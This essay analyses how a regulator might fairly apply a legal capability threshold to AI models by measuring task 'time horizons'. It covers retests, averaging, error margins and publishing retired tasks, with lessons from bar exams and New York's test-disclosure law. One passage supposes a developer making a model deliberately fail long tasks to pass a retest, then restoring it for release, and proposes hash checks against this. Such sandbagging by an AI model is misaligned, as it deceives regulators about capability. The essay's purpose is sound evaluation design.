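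METR has come close to such a retest. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, an online post named after METR's original result, quotes a 95% interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. On the revised suite of January 2026, the model's horizon was 5 hours 20 minutes, and the upper end of the interval was about 12 hours. The two estimates agree well, but they are not independent, because METR kept most of the old tasks. The upper end fell largely because the new suite had more than twice as many long tasks.

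### Freezing the model

Before any retest, the developer must freeze the model. If its weights or settings change between tests, nobody can tell whether a lower result comes from chance or from a weaker model. A developer could train the model to fail long tasks, then restore the original version for release after passing the retest. Requiring the same hash at every test and on release would prevent this.

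Freezing the model also protects a rerun on the same tasks. The developer may have seen those tasks on its servers during the first test, but a frozen model can't learn from them, as long as the harness carries no notes over between tests. The regulator must keep the harness and budget fixed too, unless the developer's complaint is about the harness.

A developer may have good reasons to change a model it cannot release, but it should then submit the changed version as a new model with its own first test. The old result should still apply to the old version. Bar examiners don't need this distinction, because they license the applicant as he or she is on the latest attempt.

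### What averaging can do

Several independent tests together are more accurate than one. The relationship between a measured horizon m and the true horizon h can be written as

log m = log h + b + e

Here b is the systematic error, which is the same in every test, and e is the random error, which differs from test to test. Averaging n independent tests divides the typical size of e by √n but leaves b unchanged. The averages below are averages of logarithms, so readings of 5 and 20 hours average to 10 hours.

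In the invented case, the 95% interval extends by a factor of 2 in each direction. If the random error follows a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, its standard error is

s = ln 2 / 1.96 = 0.354

If there is no systematic error, a model with a true horizon of 6 hours measures above the 8-hour line about 21% of the time, and one with a true horizon of 12 hours measures below it about 13% of the time. These chances are much higher than the one in a hundred that the court in *Tyler* called generous. Even so, the 6-hour model would measure above the line in three separate tests less than 1% of the time.

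How much a retest helps depends on how the regulator uses the results. If the developer may keep the lowest of three results, the 12-hour model escapes the duty about 33% of the time. That rises to 49% with Alabama's five attempts and 74% with ten. If the regulator instead averages three tests, the 12-hour model escapes only about 2% of the time, and the chance of wrongly subjecting the 6-hour model to the duty falls from 21% to 8%.

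### When every test shares the error

Now suppose the regulator always estimates human times in the same way, and this makes them 40% too long on every task. The 6-hour model's results will centre on 8.4 hours. Each new set of tasks has the same error, so further tests make the wrong answer look more certain.

| Number of tests averaged | Chance that the 6-hour model measures above 8 hours, with correct human times | The same chance if all human times are 40% too long |
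|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 55% |
| 3 | 8% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 67% |
| 100 | Almost zero | 92% |

The effect is small over three tests, but even then the retests don't help a developer whose model is really below the line. They also make the result look more precise than it is. After ten tests averaging 8.4 hours, the calculated 95% interval would run from 6.7 to 10.5 hours and exclude the true value of 6 hours.

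South Carolina's bar examination had a similar weakness. One examiner worked out how many points would raise the best paper to an A, then added that number to every paper. Craven thought it would be almost pure luck if a score of 70 under this method matched anyone's idea of minimal competence. An applicant who retook the examination could face the same marking method.

Random errors in human times can systematically distort the horizon, because the tasks listed as longest tend to be those whose times are too high. When METR added about as much random noise to the times as it thinks they already contain, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon changed by anywhere from nothing to a 150% increase. A regulator that times its fresh tasks no better than the old ones can therefore expect similar inflation. To reduce it, the regulator would need to time more people on each task.

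The repeated failures in *Jones* and the repeated results here therefore support different conclusions. Five results on the same side of the threshold are strong evidence about the applicant or the model if the errors are independent, but they may mostly be evidence about the test if the errors share a cause.

| Source of error | Does a rerun on the same tasks correct it? | Do fresh tasks correct it? |
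|---|---|---|
| A server failure or the wrong model file | Yes | Yes |
| Luck in individual runs | Largely | Largely |
| A selection of tasks that happens to suit the model | No | Largely, if the tasks come from new families |
| Accidental memorisation of particular tasks | No | Yes, unless the model has memorised the new ones too |
| A few lax scoring rules | No | Only if the new tasks have fewer |
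| Human times that are too long throughout | No | No, unless the regulator changes how it times people |
| A mistake in the curve-fitting program | No | No |
| An unsuitable harness | No | No |
| Tasks that do not represent the work the law covers | No | No, if the selection rule stays the same |

A court that followed the bar cases could reasonably accept a retest in place of a review when the developer blames chance. It would have much less reason to accept one when the developer has evidence that the human times are wrong on every suite. The regulator should settle that complaint before it uses any fresh tasks, because correcting the times may decide the case without a retest.

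### Which results should count

The statute has to say in advance how the regulator will combine the results. The figures below assume independent tests and no systematic error.

| Rule for an 8-hour line | Chance of wrongly catching a 6-hour model | Chance of missing a 12-hour model | Whom the rule favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 21% | 13% | Neither |
| Lowest of three | 1% | 33% | The developer |
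| Highest of three | 50% | 0.2% | The regulator |
| Middle of three | 11% | 4% | Neither |
| Average of three for every model | 8% | 2% | Neither |
| Average of three, but only if the developer contests a first result above the line | 5% | 14% | The developer |

Counting the lowest result rewards a developer for asking for as many tests as possible, while counting the highest means a regulator that kept testing could eventually get a result over the threshold for almost any model near it. The median of three results is less accurate than the average when errors follow a bell curve. But a single extreme result hardly affects the median, so it would be useful if one of the tests had an undetected technical failure.

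The average of three would be the most accurate of these rules overall, but it requires three sets of tasks for every model. A version that needs fewer sets would hold the two extra tests only when a developer contests a first result above the line. This is a good trade for a procedure meant to protect developers from mistakes, because it cuts the chance of wrongly catching the 6-hour model from 21% to 5% and raises the chance of missing the 12-hour model only from about 13% to 14%. The chance of a miss rises so little because most of the misses happen at the first test, when the model measures below the line and nobody asks for another.

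Under this rule the first result still counts. In the invented case, the first reading was 10 hours, so the two retests would have to average less than about 7.2 hours to bring the overall figure below 8. The regulator must fix the number of retests beforehand and complete all of them. Otherwise the developer could stop as soon as the running average fell below 8 hours, or the regulator could add tests until it rose above 8.

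Charging the developer for the retests, with a refund if the average falls below the line, would discourage hopeless requests. A developer that knows from its own testing that its model is well above 8 hours would have little reason to ask. The fee should be lower for a small company, which might otherwise be unable to afford the writing and timing of new tasks.

### A margin of error around the line

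Instead of holding more tests, the legislature could allow for random error in the line itself. It might impose the duty only when the regulator is 95% confident that the true horizon is above 8 hours. For a single test, the reading would then have to reach

8 × e^(1.645 × 0.354) ≈ 14.3 hours

The factor 1.645 comes from the bell curve, which has 5% of its area more than 1.645 standard errors above the centre. A model with a true horizon of exactly 8 hours would therefore measure 14.3 hours or more only 5% of the time. The 10-hour reading in the invented case would not trigger the duty.

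This rule strongly favours the developer. It would wrongly catch the 6-hour model less than 1% of the time but miss the 12-hour model about 69% of the time. A model would need a true horizon of nearly 26 hours before the regulator could expect to catch it in 95% of tests, but METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its revised suite of January 2026, which has no task longer than 30 hours.

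More tests reduce the necessary margin. Averaging the results of three tests lowers the figure from 14.3 to 11.2 hours, and the chance of missing the 12-hour model falls to 37%. With ten tests, the figure would be about 9.6 hours. But a margin calculated from random error does not protect against human times that are too long on every task. To allow for that too, the legislature has to add a separate amount based on evidence about the timing method. METR's possible corrections for the strongest models range from no change to a 60% cut in the measured horizon.

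A legislature more worried about dangerous models than about lost sales could instead apply the duty unless the developer showed with 95% confidence that the true horizon was below 8 hours. That would take a single reading of about 4.5 hours or less, so the 6-hour model would face the duty about 80% of the time.

The right margin depends on how much harm a duty does when it is imposed by mistake. Notifying an authority unnecessarily does a developer little harm, so a reading of 8 hours could be enough to trigger that duty. Wrongly ordering a developer to hold back a release does much more harm, so the statute could require either a reading of 14.3 hours or an average above 11.2 hours across three tests before the order takes effect. If a model's first reading fell between 8 and 14.3 hours, its developer would have to notify the authority immediately, and the regulator could use the retests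 to decide whether to hold back the release.

### Making the new tasks equally difficult

These calculations assume that the fresh tasks are as difficult as the old ones. Choosing tasks that take humans the same time does not guarantee this, because a model may find one eight-hour task much easier than another. METR's January 2026 revision raised one model's horizon by more than half and lowered another's by more than half. If a retest changed the tasks as much as that revision did, the two results might differ more because of the tasks than because of chance.

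A regulator could try to correct for a difference in difficulty by running a few public models on both sets. If their horizons were on average 20% longer on the fresh set, the regulator would divide the contested model's new result by 1.2, so a reading of 9 hours would become 7.5. But no single correction could have worked for both models in METR's revision. The reference models would need to be about as capable as the contested one, and for a leading model there may be very few.

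Creating all the sets together would be safer. Before the first test, the regulator could build one large pool of tasks, match them by length and type of work, and use a public source of random numbers to assign them to three sets. It would publish hashes of all three so that nobody could make the retest harder or easier after seeing the first result. The same people should time the tasks in every set, under the same terms.

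Retests add information only if they add tasks, so dividing an existing suite into three would not be enough. If the error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, using a third of the suite would widen the interval from a factor of 2 in each direction to a factor of 3.3. Averaging the three results would only restore the accuracy of the original test. The shortage is worst for long tasks: METR has 31 tasks of eight hours or more and would need 93 to fill three sets of the same size.

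The regulator could spread this cost by keeping the second and third sets in reserve, unseen until a developer contests a result. Each retest through a developer's own servers would still risk exposing the tasks to that developer, so the regulator would have to replace used sets faster than it would without a right to a retest.

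## Publishing tasks after they are retired

A regulator that holds retests will use up tasks, and it can publish the ones it will never use again. Anyone could then read the instructions, run the scoring program and check the results, rather than seeing only a spreadsheet of passes and failures. But a developer already bound by a result might wait a long time for this evidence.

### The LLM Olympiad

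Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, propose temporary secrecy for comparing language models. They borrow the idea from contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad, whose organisers keep the problems sealed. The organisers of an LLM Olympiad would:

1. publish the rules, including each model's budget, the reporting method and what they will release afterwards;
2. invite outsiders to submit tasks, and bar those people from entering a model in the same round;
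3. check the chosen tasks for ambiguity and scoring loopholes, seal them and publish a hash;
4. require every entrant to freeze its model before anyone outside the task committee sees a task;
5. run all the models on one harness over one or two weeks;
6. publish the scores and, two to four weeks later, the tasks, scoring code and harness.

If the organisers find a scoring bug during the evaluation, they must disclose it, correct it and rerun every model. Such corrections can greatly change how models compare. Cruz and Aji cite a study in which two models made the same number of errors on a set of school mathematics problems, but one made eight times as many as the other on a cleaned-up version.

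Cruz and Aji propose a research competition, which they have not yet run. An entrant given a wrong score would lose some prestige but could still sell its model. Cruz and Aji recommend a "lightweight appeals process" but don't say who would decide an appeal or by when. The organisers would also hide the types of task, whereas a regulator has to describe the kinds of work in advance to give fair notice.

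The Olympiad also loses little by publishing its tasks. A pilot would have 5 to 10 tasks with 100 to 500 short items each, and the sample rules allow a model 30 seconds per item. A regulator's most valuable tasks take a person eight hours or more and are much harder to replace.

### New York's test-disclosure law

New York began a much larger experiment with temporary secrecy in 1979, when it passed a law on admission tests for colleges and professional schools. Consumer and civil-rights groups had lobbied hard for it, according to Education Week (1991). A testing organisation had to file the questions and correct answers with the state within 30 days of releasing the results, and the filed material became public record. It then had 90 days to offer test takers a copy of the questions and their own marked answers. The law exempted experimental questions that did not count towards the score,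 as *Association of American Medical Colleges v. Carey* (1990) explains.

The law covered only tests given in New York, but it led the College Board, which sponsors the SAT, to disclose tests across the country.

One of the best-known errors of the period was in question 44 of the mathematics section of the Preliminary Scholastic Aptitude Test (PSAT), which about 830,000 students took in October 1980. The question asked how many faces a solid would have if it were made by joining two pyramids, one with four faces and one with five. Two faces disappear where the pyramids meet, so the expected answer was seven.

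Daniel Lowen, a 17-year-old, built a model to prove that his answer to the question was right after he learned it had been marked wrong, according to TIME's *Crumbling the Pyramids*. When the pyramids are joined, two pairs of neighbouring faces line up and become single faces, which leaves five. The Harvard Crimson's *Student Finds Third PSAT Answer* reported in April 1981 that the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which ran the test, had changed almost 250,000 scores. A Harvard graduate student who heard about the case then proved that a third answer was also correct, but ETS refused to give credit for it.

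Lowen lived in Florida, so New York's law did not itself entitle him to see the question. But his case shows that a test taker who knows which answer the examiners expected can find a mistake they missed. In 1982, students again found a flawed question, and ETS had to rescore 300,000 tests, according to Education Week's *Students Outsmart S.A.T. Again; 300,000 Tests Will Be Rescored* (1982).

ETS also checked whether it could have found the pyramid error from its own data. Wainer (1981), in *Pyramid Power*, examined the answers of almost 830,000 students and concluded that even a detailed statistical analysis would have given no clue to the mistake. A regulator can release run-by-run results while its tasks stay hidden, but a horizon test covers far fewer models than the PSAT had students, so those results are even less likely to reveal a wrong answer in a scoring rule.

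### The medical colleges' lawsuit

In 1979 the Association of American Medical Colleges, which sponsors the Medical College Admission Test (MCAT), sued New York, arguing that the state's disclosure law conflicted with the association's federal copyright. The MCAT had about 300 questions, and the association had released one old test for practice, only because it had already leaked. The association said that it would have to write an expensive new test each time and would eventually run out of usable questions, according to Education Week (1990).

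Federal judge Neal McCurn exempted the association in January 1980 while the case continued, and ruled in its favour ten years later. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed his decision in *Association of American Medical Colleges v. Cuomo* (1991). Copyright law allows some copying without the owner's permission as "fair use", and an important factor is how much the copying reduces the work's value. The state's expert thought the association might be able to reuse published questions. The appeals court held that this disagreement needed a trial and sent the case back to McCurn. It also wrote that, because the law had such good aims, the state could legitimately expect the association to make some accommodation.

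The association did not have to comply while the case was back before McCurn. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear its appeal in October 1991, and no court appears to have published a final ruling on the copyright question. The statute, New York Education Law's *Disclosure of Test Contents* (2023), now treats the MCAT separately and requires its sponsor to file only one version of the test every four years.

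One appeals judge, Daniel Mahoney, thought there might be no conflict with copyright. In his view, a state could require an examination's author to give up some of their copyright protection in exchange for permission to hold the examination there. A regulator can avoid the dispute by buying the right to publish a task when it buys the task from an outside author.

### How the other test makers responded

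Most other test makers published some of their tests but offered fewer test dates in New York than elsewhere. They also withheld some special tests from the state because disclosure cost too much, according to Education Week (1990). In 1990 the College Board, ETS and others brought their own copyright suit. They told McCurn they would have to cancel 13 New York test dates in 1995–96 if they had to publish every version.

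In *College Entrance Examination Bd. v. Pataki* (1995), Judge McCurn found that published tests had lost substantially all their value to the organisations that wrote them. He ordered a compromise that would apply until the case was decided. Each year the organisations would publish up to four versions of the SAT, two of the Graduate Record Examination and five of an English test for foreign students. They could keep further versions secret if they warned test takers.

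New York replied that the organisations had published tests for years without apparent harm to their quality. The sponsor of a test for business schools had published every version throughout the 1980s. When it asked for a similar order in 1992, McCurn refused, noting that it had waited ten years to complain. At least one sponsor was therefore able to publish its test frequently, but others offered fewer test dates to avoid doing so.

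New York later wrote similar limits into its law, replacing its original requirement to publish after nearly every test with a yearly quota for the largest tests. The College Board has to publish four versions of the SAT if it holds seven or more regular test dates a year in the state, and all of them if it holds three or fewer.

The argument for reusing old questions is much weaker when AI models take the test. The state's expert, Walter Haney, had suggested that once enough questions were public, students would find it easier to learn the subject than to memorise them. By 1995 he agreed that test makers needed more research before relying on this. An AI model can train on thousands of published tasks, so a large collection gives little protection against memorisation. Cruz and Aji cite an experiment in which some models' accuracy fell by up to 13% on new problems that closely resembled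 a large public set of school mathematics problems. A regulator should therefore never put a published task back into a binding test.

### What a sample of published tasks shows

A regulator could publish some of its tasks and keep the rest for later tests. If it chooses k tasks at random from a large pool in which a share d is defective, the chance that the sample contains at least one defect is

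P = 1 − (1 − d)^k

If 10% of the pool is defective, this gives the 65% chance mentioned earlier for ten published tasks. If 30% is defective, which is roughly OpenAI's estimate for SWE-bench Pro, the chance is about 97%. Both figures assume readers notice every defect. If they notice only 70% of defects, the 65% chance falls to 52%.

If a sample of ten tasks has no defects, outsiders can rule out, with 95% confidence, only a defect rate above about 26% in the whole pool. If three of the ten are defective, the rate in the whole pool could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. Outsiders could tell from such a sample that a test was badly made, but they could not estimate how much the defects changed a particular horizon measurement.

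The only scoring defect that helps a developer that wants a lower horizon is a test that checks too little. OpenAI's reviewers found two rates for this defect in SWE-bench Pro, 4.1% and 9.4%. At those rates, the chance that ten published tasks would include at least one is 34% and 63%, respectively.

Even a defect that helps the developer's case may not be enough to change the result. In the earlier example with 50 tasks, the developer suspected three scoring rules and had to prove all three faulty to bring its horizon below 8 hours. If the regulator publishes ten of the 50 tasks at random, the ten have about a 50% chance of including at least one of the three suspect tasks, but only a 0.6% chance of including all three. A proven defect in a published task should therefore entitle the developer to a sealed review of similar tasks that are still secret.

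### What publication costs

Suppose that a regulator has 31 long tasks, as METR did in January 2026, and publishes ten without replacing them. An estimate that rests on the long tasks would then have a larger standard error by a factor of

√(31 / 21) ≈ 1.21

That is an increase of about 21%. If the interval in the invented case widened by the same proportion, it would go from 5–20 hours to about 4.3–23 hours. Under a statute that restricts a model only when the regulator is 95% confident that its horizon is above 8 hours, the reading needed to restrict it would rise from 14.3 to 16.2 hours. Fewer tasks would therefore make a capable model less likely to be restricted.

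A second release of ten would leave 11 long tasks and make the standard error 68% larger than at the start, and a third would leave one long task.

The formula assumes the tasks are independent and equally informative. METR's experience suggests that the real loss could be greater. When METR increased its long tasks from 14 to 31, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the best estimate to 2.3 times. Under the square-root rule, going back to 14 tasks should raise it only to about 3.4 times. METR changed other tasks in the same revision, so this is only a rough check.

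Publishing one task can also spoil others that resemble it. If each of the ten published tasks closely resembled a different one of the remaining 21, the regulator would have to withdraw 20 tasks after the first release instead of ten.

The cost of replacing ten tasks is modest for a government. If the tasks take 16 hours on average and the regulator wants four successful human attempts at each, the attempts would require 640 hours of skilled work, or $64,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. Writing the tasks, checking the scoring rules and paying for failed attempts would add to this. Finding enough qualified people may be a greater obstacle than the cost.

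The regulator cannot count on its tasks going out of date before it publishes them. The best models may soon complete eight-hour tasks easily, but as long as the legal line is at 8 hours, the regulator will need tasks of about that length to test other developers' models.

Publication has one benefit that partly offsets its drawbacks. If the regulator chooses the published tasks at random, it can later compare a new model's success rates on published and secret tasks of the same length. Much higher success on the published tasks would suggest that the model had trained on them. METR lacked matching secret tasks for this comparison when it examined Claude Opus 4.6's results.

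### When the deadline has already passed

If a horizon statute copied the EPA's 30-day deadline for requesting a hearing, a developer on the Olympiad's timetable would receive the tasks between two and 16 days before the deadline. Under New York's original timetable, the state might not receive the questions until the thirtieth day, and the developer might wait 120 days for its own copy.

A regulator that wants to use its tasks for a year cannot meet either timetable. A developer bound by a measurement in January would see the tasks the following January at the earliest, when its model might already be obsolete. Later developers would benefit from the corrections, but the first developer would already have lost its sales.

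The statute should therefore allow a proven defect to reopen the decision. ETS and the College Board have changed some old scores for this reason. The pyramid question had already appeared on an SAT in 1979, according to Math Lair's *Errors on the Mathematics Section of the SAT*, a page on a hobby mathematics website. ETS raised the scores of students who had taken that test a year before they applied to college. It did not change older students' scores, presumably because colleges had already accepted or rejected those students.

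A developer that has abandoned its model is in much the same position as the older students. A corrected result cannot recover its lost sales, although the regulator could still refund a fine or the cost of a failed challenge. But if the order still blocks the developer from releasing the model or a later version, the regulator can lift the restriction at once.

An application to reopen could have four conditions:

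- the developer applies within 60 days of publication;
- it could not reasonably have found the defect earlier;
- the defect affected its own model's runs;
- correcting the defect, together with any others found in a sealed review, brings the horizon below the line.

The Clean Air Act has a similar rule for new evidence, but it applies only while an appeals court is reviewing the decision. A separate right to reopen would also protect a developer that never appealed because it had no evidence at the time.

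The regulator must also decide how to treat every other model it tested with the faulty task. The Olympiad's rule would require it to rerun them all. That is fair in a competition, where the ranking has to be consistent, but it could cause problems under a statute. Suppose a developer released a model after a reading of 7 hours, and a year later the regulator found that one of its scoring rules had rejected correct work. The corrected reading might be 9 hours, but the developer would have relied on the official result in good faith.

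The College Board avoided this problem when a teacher found a flawed question in the PSAT's writing section. It removed the question and raised almost 500,000 scores without lowering any (Li, 2003, *PSAT scores raised to fix error*). A regulator could likewise correct old results only in the developer's favour. If a correction suggested that a released model was above the line, the regulator could test it again on new tasks and impose the duty from then on. This would leave some capable models unrestricted for a few more weeks, but it would not punish a developer for trusting the regulator's measurement.

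New York's law also helps spread news of defects in a simple way. When a test taker or a college questions a published item, the testing organisation must add the complaint to a file within 60 days, and any reply within 30 days of sending it. Anyone can ask for copies. If a horizon regulator kept a file like this, a developer could learn about a defect that someone else had found in its test.

### How often to publish

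| When the regulator publishes | What a developer already bound gains | Effect on incentives | Effect on the supply of long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every test | The full text, possibly before the deadline | The regulator has to write tasks quickly and may test fewer models | It must replace all of them each time |
| On a fixed schedule | Usually nothing, unless it can reopen the decision | The regulator knows that outsiders may eventually read any task | It must replace a known number each year |
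| Only after a successful challenge | Little that its experts have not already found | The regulator has a reason to resist challenges | Small, because faulty tasks need repair or removal anyway |

Publishing the tasks after every test is fairest to the developer being tested, but it would be very hard to sustain. A regulator that tested ten models a year with 31 long tasks each would need 310 new tasks every year. It might write them carelessly, which would create more of the defects that publication is meant to expose. It might also test less often, as New York's test makers did.

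Publishing only after a successful challenge uses up the fewest tasks, but outsiders would see only tasks already proved faulty, so they could not estimate how common defects are in the rest of the suite. Developers have little reason to report a scoring rule that rejects correct work, since it lowers their measured horizons. Academic researchers do not benefit from lower horizons, but under this policy they could not look for such faults because they would see a task only after someone else had proved it faulty.

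A fixed schedule is the best of these policies for a regulator with few long tasks, provided the regulator chooses which tasks to publish at random after their last use. New York lets test makers decide in advance which test dates will lead to publication, so a test maker could save its most carefully checked versions for those dates. A regulator that does not know which tasks it will publish has to check them all. It could publish ten random tasks a year, plus any that a challenge had proved defective, since it would have to withdraw or repair those anyway.

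Some tasks may be too dangerous to publish even after retirement, such as those that involve attacking computer networks. Cruz and Aji suggest delaying their release or blacking out the harmful parts. If the regulator leaves them out altogether, readers won't be able to judge their quality from the published sample, so sealed review by experts or an examination by a judge would be the only outside check on them.
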